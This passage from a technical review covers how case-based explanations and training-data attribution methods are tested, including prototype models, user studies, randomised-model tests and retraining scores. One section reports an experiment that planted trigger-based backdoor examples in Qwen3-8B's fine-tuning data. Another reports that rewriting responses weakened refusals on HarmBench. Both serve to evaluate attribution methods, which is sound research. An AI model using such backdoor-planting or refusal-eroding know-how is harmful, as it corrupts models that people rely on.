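Since then, researchers have worked on other weaknesses of prototype models. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, observe that a class's prototypes often repeat one another. They choose more varied ones by clustering features from large pretrained vision models. *OPAL* (2026) describes a model that gives each class five prototypes in perpendicular directions, which encourages each to respond to a different part, such as a cat's ears.

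*Beyond Patches* (2025) tests faithfulness by removing the most important concepts from a decision and measuring how far accuracy falls. On bird images, removing the top three concepts lowered accuracy by 55.6% when the model had a module for extracting sparse concepts, and by 4.9% when it didn't. The larger fall means the displayed concepts matter more to the model's answers. But a small fall doesn't prove that an explanation is false. If a class gets one point from each of ten prototypes and its closest rival has six points in total, removing three prototypes still leaves the first class ahead by 7 to 6, though all ten contributed to its score. The fall in accuracy also tends to be larger when the model has fewer prototypes.

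*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) deals with the mixing of information between patches. The contribution of part $k$ to the score of class $c$ is

$$z_c^{(k)}=s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big)$$

where $f_k$ describes the part, $P_{ck}$ is the prototype of that part for the class, $w_k$ is the proportion of the object that the part covers, and $s$ is a learned scale. A perfect match contributes zero and a worse one subtracts from the score. For example, if $s=10$ and a head covers 20% of the bird and has a cosine of 0.9, it contributes −0.2. Pairs of parts contribute in a similar way. Because $f_k$ depends only on the patches credited to that part, the body can't affect the score for the head. This makes the location reliable, but compression marks on the head could still influence the match. To find out what two embeddings have in common, an experimenter still needs further tests, much like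 the tables of token pairs used for text.

### Do displayed cases help people?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of explanation, including ProtoPNet's prototypes, on 950 people. They hid the names of the bird species so that participants had to rely on the explanations. When participants saw one prediction at a time with its matching prototypes, they accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions but also 53.6% of its incorrect ones.

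Those figures imply very little practical benefit. If a model is right 80% of the time and people accept its predictions at these rates, 84.5% of the predictions they accept will be right. In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% of the time with heat maps of the important image regions, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These figures cover only images that the models had classified correctly.

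Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's scores, but the reported significance levels imply that each comparison used only about ten data points, so this is weak evidence of a mismatch. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for asking people to make fine distinctions on vague scales and for hiding the model's similarity scores. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because people in pilot studies struggled with the full version. The study asked participants to guess a model's own output only for the two heat-map methods, so it doesn't show whether prototypes help people predict a model.

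Other studies showed people similar training examples for a network that doesn't vote. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) extended an earlier experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane. They used feature weights from a network that reads handwritten digits to find the three nearest training images, and asked people to rate the network's answers from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). Showing these examples raised the average rating of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in another. Ratings of correct answers didn't change reliably. People still recognised most of the errors, but the examples made them look slightly more acceptable, perhaps because a badly written 6 seems a reasonable 0 beside zeros that look like it.

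Familiarity with the subject makes a much larger difference. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), 96 English speakers judged a network's readings of ordinary digits and of digits in Kannada, an Indian script, with three similar training images to help them each time. They spotted 77% of the errors on ordinary digits but only 43% on Kannada ones. Everyone saw the training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the images helped, but they clearly didn't make up for a lack of knowledge.

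Examples that form an analogy might work better. Hüllermeier points out that people can't easily judge how similar is similar enough, and suggests explaining decisions this way instead. The manager of a journal rated B could see two other journals, one rated A and one rated B, that differ mainly in how many articles they publish. The manager could then see another A-rated journal that differs from their own in the same way. This would at least show which difference mattered and how large it had to be.

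### When a designer can choose

A designer can build in a vote only if the model can still be changed. Papernot and McDaniel's method needs a trained network, its layer outputs and its labelled training data. KernelICL works on new tables after being fine-tuned once, but ProtoPNet must be trained for each new set of classes. All three methods classify inputs into a limited set of labels. The closest equivalent for text is the kNN-LM, but its vote supplies only part of each prediction.

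To explain why an existing model gave a particular answer, an investigator has to recover the cases and the similarity relation from that model. Building a voting model wouldn't settle the question, because it might give the same answer from different cases. If the company that runs the existing model provides only its text output, the investigator can't examine the model's layers, but can still remove or rearrange demonstrations in the prompt and compare the model's answers with those of explicit case-based and rule-based programs.

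## Checking that the recovered cases and similarity are the ones the model used

An investigator who has recovered a set of cases and a similarity relation can put both into the voting formula and compare the result with the model's answers. The result should match if the model used those cases and that similarity relation. But a match is very weak evidence that it did, because it is possible to construct cases and a similarity relation that perfectly reproduce any classifier's answers.

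### Any classifier fits a case-based description

Take any classifier $f$ and any collection of labelled cases, and call a case similar to the input $x$ exactly when its label equals $f(x)$:

$$s(x,x_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i=f(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every case with any weight then votes for $f(x)$, so the vote returns $f(x)$ whenever that label occurs among the cases. Suppose the clerk who weighs envelopes remembers four of them. Those of 60 and 80 grams went at the standard rate, and those of 120 and 150 grams cost more. When he charges more for an envelope of 130 grams, the definition makes the two expensive envelopes similar to it, and both vote for the higher price. The description fits his decision perfectly even though he only read the scale, and it would fit equally well if he had tossed a coin.

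The trick works because its definition of similarity uses the answer that similarity should explain. An account of a model therefore has to define similarity without using the model's output. It is easy to break this rule by accident, for example by comparing inputs in the last layer of an accurate classifier. Inputs with the same answer usually lie close together there, however the network arrived at the answer, so a vote among neighbours will agree with almost any such network. It is safer to compare the inputs themselves, or their vectors in a layer where the answer can't yet be read off.

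A similarity relation with enough adjustable numbers can meet this requirement and still be worthless. With 50 test inputs and 10 cases, there are 500 similarity scores, and someone free to choose each score could reproduce any 50 answers whose labels occur among the cases. The relation must therefore also predict the answers to inputs that were not used to fit it.

A true account has to predict what happens to the answer when somebody alters the cases or their features, as well as the answers for new inputs. For example, an account might count two envelopes as similar if both weigh more than 100 grams or neither does. This relation is defined without the price, and with the four remembered envelopes it predicts what the clerk will charge for every new one. But if someone changes the 120-gram case to the standard rate, the vote for the higher rate falls from 1 to 0.5 for every envelope over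 100 grams, while the clerk's charges stay the same.

Altering cases stored in a network's weights means retraining the network, and a clerk who had learned his limit from the altered envelopes might have settled on a different one. The pattern of changes can still show which account is right. With the 120-gram envelope at the standard rate, he would probably set the limit between 120 and 150 grams and still charge more for a 200-gram envelope, whereas the vote on that envelope would be evenly split.

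### Three minimal tests

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, proposed three tests that any method should pass if it explains a prediction by showing similar training examples:

1. The method should rank the training examples differently for a trained network and for one with random weights.
2. The example it ranks highest should have the label that the network predicted.
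3. The example it ranks highest should belong to the same subclass as the test input. To create subclasses, Hanawa and colleagues assigned the original classes at random to two new ones, A and B, and trained the network to tell only A from B.

They tested 14 measures of similarity on six datasets of images, texts and tables. The table gives the results for eight of the measures, with success rates averaged over the experiments.

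| Measure | Randomised model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence function, scaled to length 1 | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
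| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Seven of the 14 measures passed the randomised-model test, but Hanawa and colleagues judged that only the gradient cosine did well on all three tests. Influence functions did badly on the other two tests because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for test inputs of many classes. TrackStar avoids this problem by scaling its vectors to length 1.

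Failing these tests can rule a method out, but passing them is only weak evidence for it. The empty definition of similarity above, which calls a case similar when its label equals the model's answer, always passes the same-class test. With ten equally common classes, it also passes the randomised-model test, because the trained and random networks usually give different answers and the average correlation between the two rankings is about zero. It fails only the subclass test, where it picks the right subclass a fifth of the time if A and B each contain five original classes of equal size.

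The labels also help the gradient cosine somewhat. For a simple linear classifier, it is the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of their residuals. A residual is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the label's entry. The cosine of the residuals is never negative for two examples with the same label, but it can be negative when the labels differ. Hanawa and colleagues found that this cosine alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient matters too.

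Hanawa and colleagues present the class and subclass tests as checks of plausibility (whether an explanation would convince a user), not of faithfulness. Plausibility and faithfulness can conflict. Gao and Gao found readers that match demonstrations almost entirely by class. A faithful account of those readers would fail a test that also required a match on topic. Hanawa and colleagues did check that their own networks distinguished the subclasses.

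### Predicting the results of retraining

Stronger evidence comes from predicting what happens when the training data changes. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a standard measure of this, the linear datamodeling score. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each containing half of it.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output for the test input.
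3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the rank correlation.

With $n$ subsets and no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$. Suppose four subsets have predicted ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and actual ranks of 1, 3, 2 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so the score is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Four of the 24 possible orders score at least this well, so a useless method would do so one time in six. Researchers therefore use many more subsets, typically 100. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the researchers also trained several models on each subset with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can give different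 outputs. With five seeds, 100 subsets take 500 training runs.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this randomness lowers the score. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. If $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation with no training noise, averaging $R$ runs per subset gives

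$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The formula applies to the ordinary correlation, which was close to the rank correlation in their experiments. The last two columns of the table give the formula's values for a perfect attribution method, for which $\rho_\infty=1$.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Highest score, 1 run | Highest score, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
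| BERT, questions and sentences | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.45 with one run per subset would be nearly perfect for the photographs but poor for the questions. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-run scores with two to five times fewer training runs. They also corrected the bias from using few subsets. On the photographs, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

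*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a rank correlation, even one computed exactly, doesn't measure whether the predicted changes have the right size. Multiplying every attribution score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged.

Adding up individual scores also cannot capture some interactions between documents. Suppose documents A and B each give half of a fact, C and D each give half of another, and either whole fact is enough for the model to answer. Models trained on A and B or on C and D succeed, but models trained on A and C or on B and D fail. No individual scores can predict this, because the two successful pairs contain the same four documents as the two unsuccessful pairs, so their predictions must have the same total.

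The score is even less informative about a short list of important cases. Suppose half of 10,000 training examples each raise an output by 1, the other half each lower it by 1, and ten more examples each raise it by 10. Those ten account for about 9% of the variance between random halves of the data. A method that estimated their effects as zero and got the rest right would still reach a correlation of about 0.95, despite missing the cases an investigator would most want to see.

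### Removing a property and looking for its source

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the training sentences ranked as most influential were of the kind the model had learned from. They split the training text into sentences that had a certain property and sentences that didn't, then trained one model on all the text and another on only the sentences without the property. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, since it had presumably learned these from the sentences removed for the second. For each of these items, they ranked the training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

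Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties they tested were grammatical, and each test item was a pair of sentences, only one of them grammatical. They also tested facts from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer highest for all three wordings of the fact. They restricted the main analysis to facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the training text. Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, had 601 such facts, and Wikipedia had 3,221.

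They compared three influence methods: gradient cosine, TrackStar and K-FAC. For each test item, the methods searched about five million sentences and ranked them by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. BM25, the keyword search formula, served as a baseline. These are the results for the largest grammar model and the two fact models:

| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, property removed | Top ten with property, best influence method | Keyword search |
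|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
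| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

The influence methods usually find relevant sentences, but often most of the sentences in a list of ten lack the property. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient cosine, which Hanawa and colleagues recommended, was consistently the weakest. So a measure can pass the minimal tests and still be worse than other measures at finding where a model learned something.

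Keyword search with BM25 gets a perfect score on "himself". The two sentences differ only in the reflexive pronoun, so subtracting one score from the other presumably leaves a search for sentences that contain "himself". BM25 would completely fail the randomised-model test, because its results don't depend on the model. An investigator needs both kinds of test, because recovering the right sentences isn't enough to show that a method describes the model.

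Many of the sentences without the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" could teach a model something about "The boy hurt himself". In the top ten for Wikipedia facts, 66% of the sentences K-FAC returned had only one of the two names, 19% had both, and 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." (the categories overlap). Scaling every gradient to length 1 removes the extreme examples that Hanawa and colleagues found, but it also gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight, which Sindlinger and colleagues blame for the fragments.

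The methods may not be the only reason so few facts were recovered. The full Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts, and the model trained without the relevant sentences got 261 of these wrong. But overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, or about 100 facts, so the second model must have gained about 160 that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that such gains can occur because removing the sentences about Warsaw, for example, makes the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" to questions about other capitals. If retraining also caused about 160 losses unrelated to the missing sentences, then most of the 261 facts were poor test items. Training each model with several seeds would show how many facts are gained or lost by chance, but Sindlinger and colleagues were able to use only one.

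They also knew which sentence in each pair was correct, an advantage that an investigator with a real answer would lack. For "himself" and "anymore", the rankings were much worse without the incorrect sentence to subtract.

### Which change does the score predict?

Two attribution methods can both be accurate and still disagree, because they may estimate the effects of different changes. In the earlier two-weight example, A had the larger effect after one training step, and B had the larger effect after a long run.

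Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, list three things to specify before comparing methods: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training example and the training that follows. They tested these choices on a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute the effects accurately. Varying one choice at a time often changed the ranking. The rankings for a single training step and for full retraining after a tiny change in weight were almost uncorrelated. With all three choices fixed, the remaining disagreement measured approximation error, which grew with the size of the change.

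The choice of behaviour mattered most when they planted known causes in the data. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions and added backdoor examples, which teach the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appears in a particular kind of context. Other examples paired the same trigger with correct answers in other contexts. A good method should rank the harmful examples highest and not flag the harmless ones.

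Li and colleagues scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.1 for a random one. TracIn scored 0.481 when the behaviour was measured by the average loss over the whole response, 0.104 when measured by the loss on the explanation, and 0.872 when measured by the model's score for the answer token. Removing the top tenth of the data in this last ranking cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions. This is much better evidence than the ranking alone, because it shows that the model needed those examples to learn the behaviour.

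Similarity between internal vectors scored 0.492, but it selected harmless examples with the trigger about twice as often as random selection did. The fine-tuned model was still right about 94% of the time when the trigger appeared in other contexts, so it had learned to combine the trigger with the context. Matching on the trigger alone therefore doesn't describe what this model counts as similar, even though it finds many of the right cases.

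No measure of behaviour was best in every experiment. When Li and colleagues corrupted the answers in some examples and the explanations in others, the answer token's score found the corrupted answers well, but the loss on the explanation was better for finding the corrupted explanations. In another experiment, on mislabelled photographs, switching from the loss to the score for the correct label improved TracIn's results but worsened those of a version of influence functions. An investigator who tries several measures and reports the one with the most convincing cases will get a result that looks stronger than it is, so it is better to choose the measure on planted examples and then apply it unchanged to the real question.

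### Deleting a case and rewriting it

If an influence score is right, removing the examples that most support a behaviour should weaken the behaviour, and giving them extra weight should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), using four open-weight language models with one to seven billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer questions that have no answer. They then selected 2.5% from each end of the ranking and retrained the models after deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight. As a control, they did the same to random examples.

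The results were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what was predicted. Varying the extra weight didn't produce a steady trend either. But when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the responses, the behaviour changed strongly in whichever direction the new responses encouraged, and more than when they rewrote random examples.

They found the same contrast when the behaviour was refusing harmful requests. These are the scores of OLMo2-7B on HarmBench, a set of such requests, where a higher score is safer and the unaltered model scored 0.841:

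| Change to the training examples | Examples that should support refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the selected examples did less damage than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe, so the first two rows don't support the influence scores. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the success of rewriting doesn't support them either, because a new response has a different gradient, whose effect the original score wasn't computed to predict.

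Rewriting does test something useful about similarity. In a similarity-weighted vote, suppose a case has weight $w$ and label $y$, and the vote's answer is $\hat y$. The two interventions change the answer by

$$\Delta_{\text{delete}}=\frac{w(\hat y-y)}{1-w},\qquad \Delta_{\text{rewrite}}=w(y'-y)$$

where $y'$ is the new label. If 100 cases each have a weight of 0.01 and the label 1, deleting any one of them changes nothing, because the others already agree with it. Rewriting its label to 0 lowers the answer from 1 to 0.99, and rewriting 30 of them lowers it to 0.70. Rewriting therefore shows how closely the case matches the test input, whereas the effect of deletion also depends on what the other cases say.

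This could explain Luo and colleagues' results if many fine-tuning examples teach the same behaviour and can replace one another. The influence ranking would then have identified questions that matter to the behaviour without showing which examples were responsible for it. Their experiments don't show that this is the explanation, and a network that applied a learned rule about unanswerable questions could respond to rewriting in the same way. An investigator should report both interventions. Only deletion or reweighting tests whether the model would have answered differently without the original case.

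### Checking the similarity relation

The experiments above mostly test whether a method found the right cases. The similarity relation needs separate checks, which don't require retraining when the cases are in the prompt.

The most direct test compares pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, including features that should have little effect. Suppose an investigator has concluded that a shared class multiplies a case's weight by 8.2 and a shared topic multiplies it by 1.2. The prompt has two demonstrations with different labels. The first shares only its class with the test input and the second shares neither feature, so the first should get 8.2/9.2, or 89%, of the weight. Changing the first demonstration's topic to match the test input should raise its share only to 91%. Changing the second demonstration's class to match instead should lower the first one's share to 50%. If the topic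 change has nearly as large an effect as the class change, the inferred similarity relation is wrong, even if it fitted the original prompts well.

An edit inside the model also needs a control, because any large enough change can disrupt an answer. The usual control is a random component, such as the random heads and directions that Gao and Gao used. Random directions are a fairly weak control, because in a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any particular feature, so editing along it may barely change anything the model uses. The direction of another real feature is a stricter control. If exchanging the topic component moves the answer as much as exchanging the class component does, the model isn't matching by class alone.

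Neither control shows that the recovery method works when the truth is unlike what the investigator expects. An experimenter can test this on a model where the right answer is known, either because the model's design exposes it or because someone planted it. In a kNN-LM, for example, the retrieved entries and their voting weights are on record. The experimenter can apply the recovery method using only the model's inputs and outputs, then compare the cases and weights it recovers with the record. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on an ordinary transformer. Success is less conclusive, because an ordinary network may combine its cases differently from an explicit vote, and because planted patterns such as backdoors are often stronger and narrower than natural ones.

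The last check is to predict results under conditions that differ from those used for fitting, such as more demonstrations, unequal numbers per class, longer texts or new topics. Held-out examples of the same kind aren't enough, because two quite different formulas can agree over a narrow range. Gao and Gao's softmax formula failed this check when they added demonstrations. They had set a limit for acceptable error, so they had to count the result as a failure. Without such a limit, an investigator can easily describe a poor prediction as roughly right.

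### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity computed from the answer | Near-perfect agreement, but the model's answer stays the same when the cases' labels change | Compare inputs or early layers, then relabel cases |
| A ranking that doesn't depend on the model | An untrained network gets the same list of cases | Randomised-model test |
| A few examples with very large gradients | The same cases rank highest for unrelated test inputs | Same-class test, repeated with gradients scaled to length 1 |
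| Matching on wording alone | A keyword search finds the same cases | Keyword baseline and pairs that differ in one feature |
| Cases that share only part of the relevant condition | Harmless examples with the trigger rank high | Planted examples that have one feature without the other |
| Cases that can replace one another | Deleting any one has no effect, but deleting all of them does | Delete groups of cases, and rewrite their labels |
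| Scores for a different change from the one of interest | Two accurate methods disagree | Specify the behaviour, the change and the training that follows |
| Noise from retraining | Scores are low or vary between seeds | Several runs per subset, with a correction for noise |
| Right order, wrong size | High rank correlation, but the answer changes much more or less than predicted | Compare predicted and actual changes in the same units |
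| Important cases missing from the list | Good prediction over random halves of the data, but deleting the listed cases does little | Train with and without a known property |
| An edit that disrupts the model in general | Editing an unrelated feature has as large an effect | Random components and other real features as controls |
| A similarity relation fitted too closely | Good fit, but large errors with more cases or new topics | Prediction under new conditions, with the acceptable error fixed beforehand |
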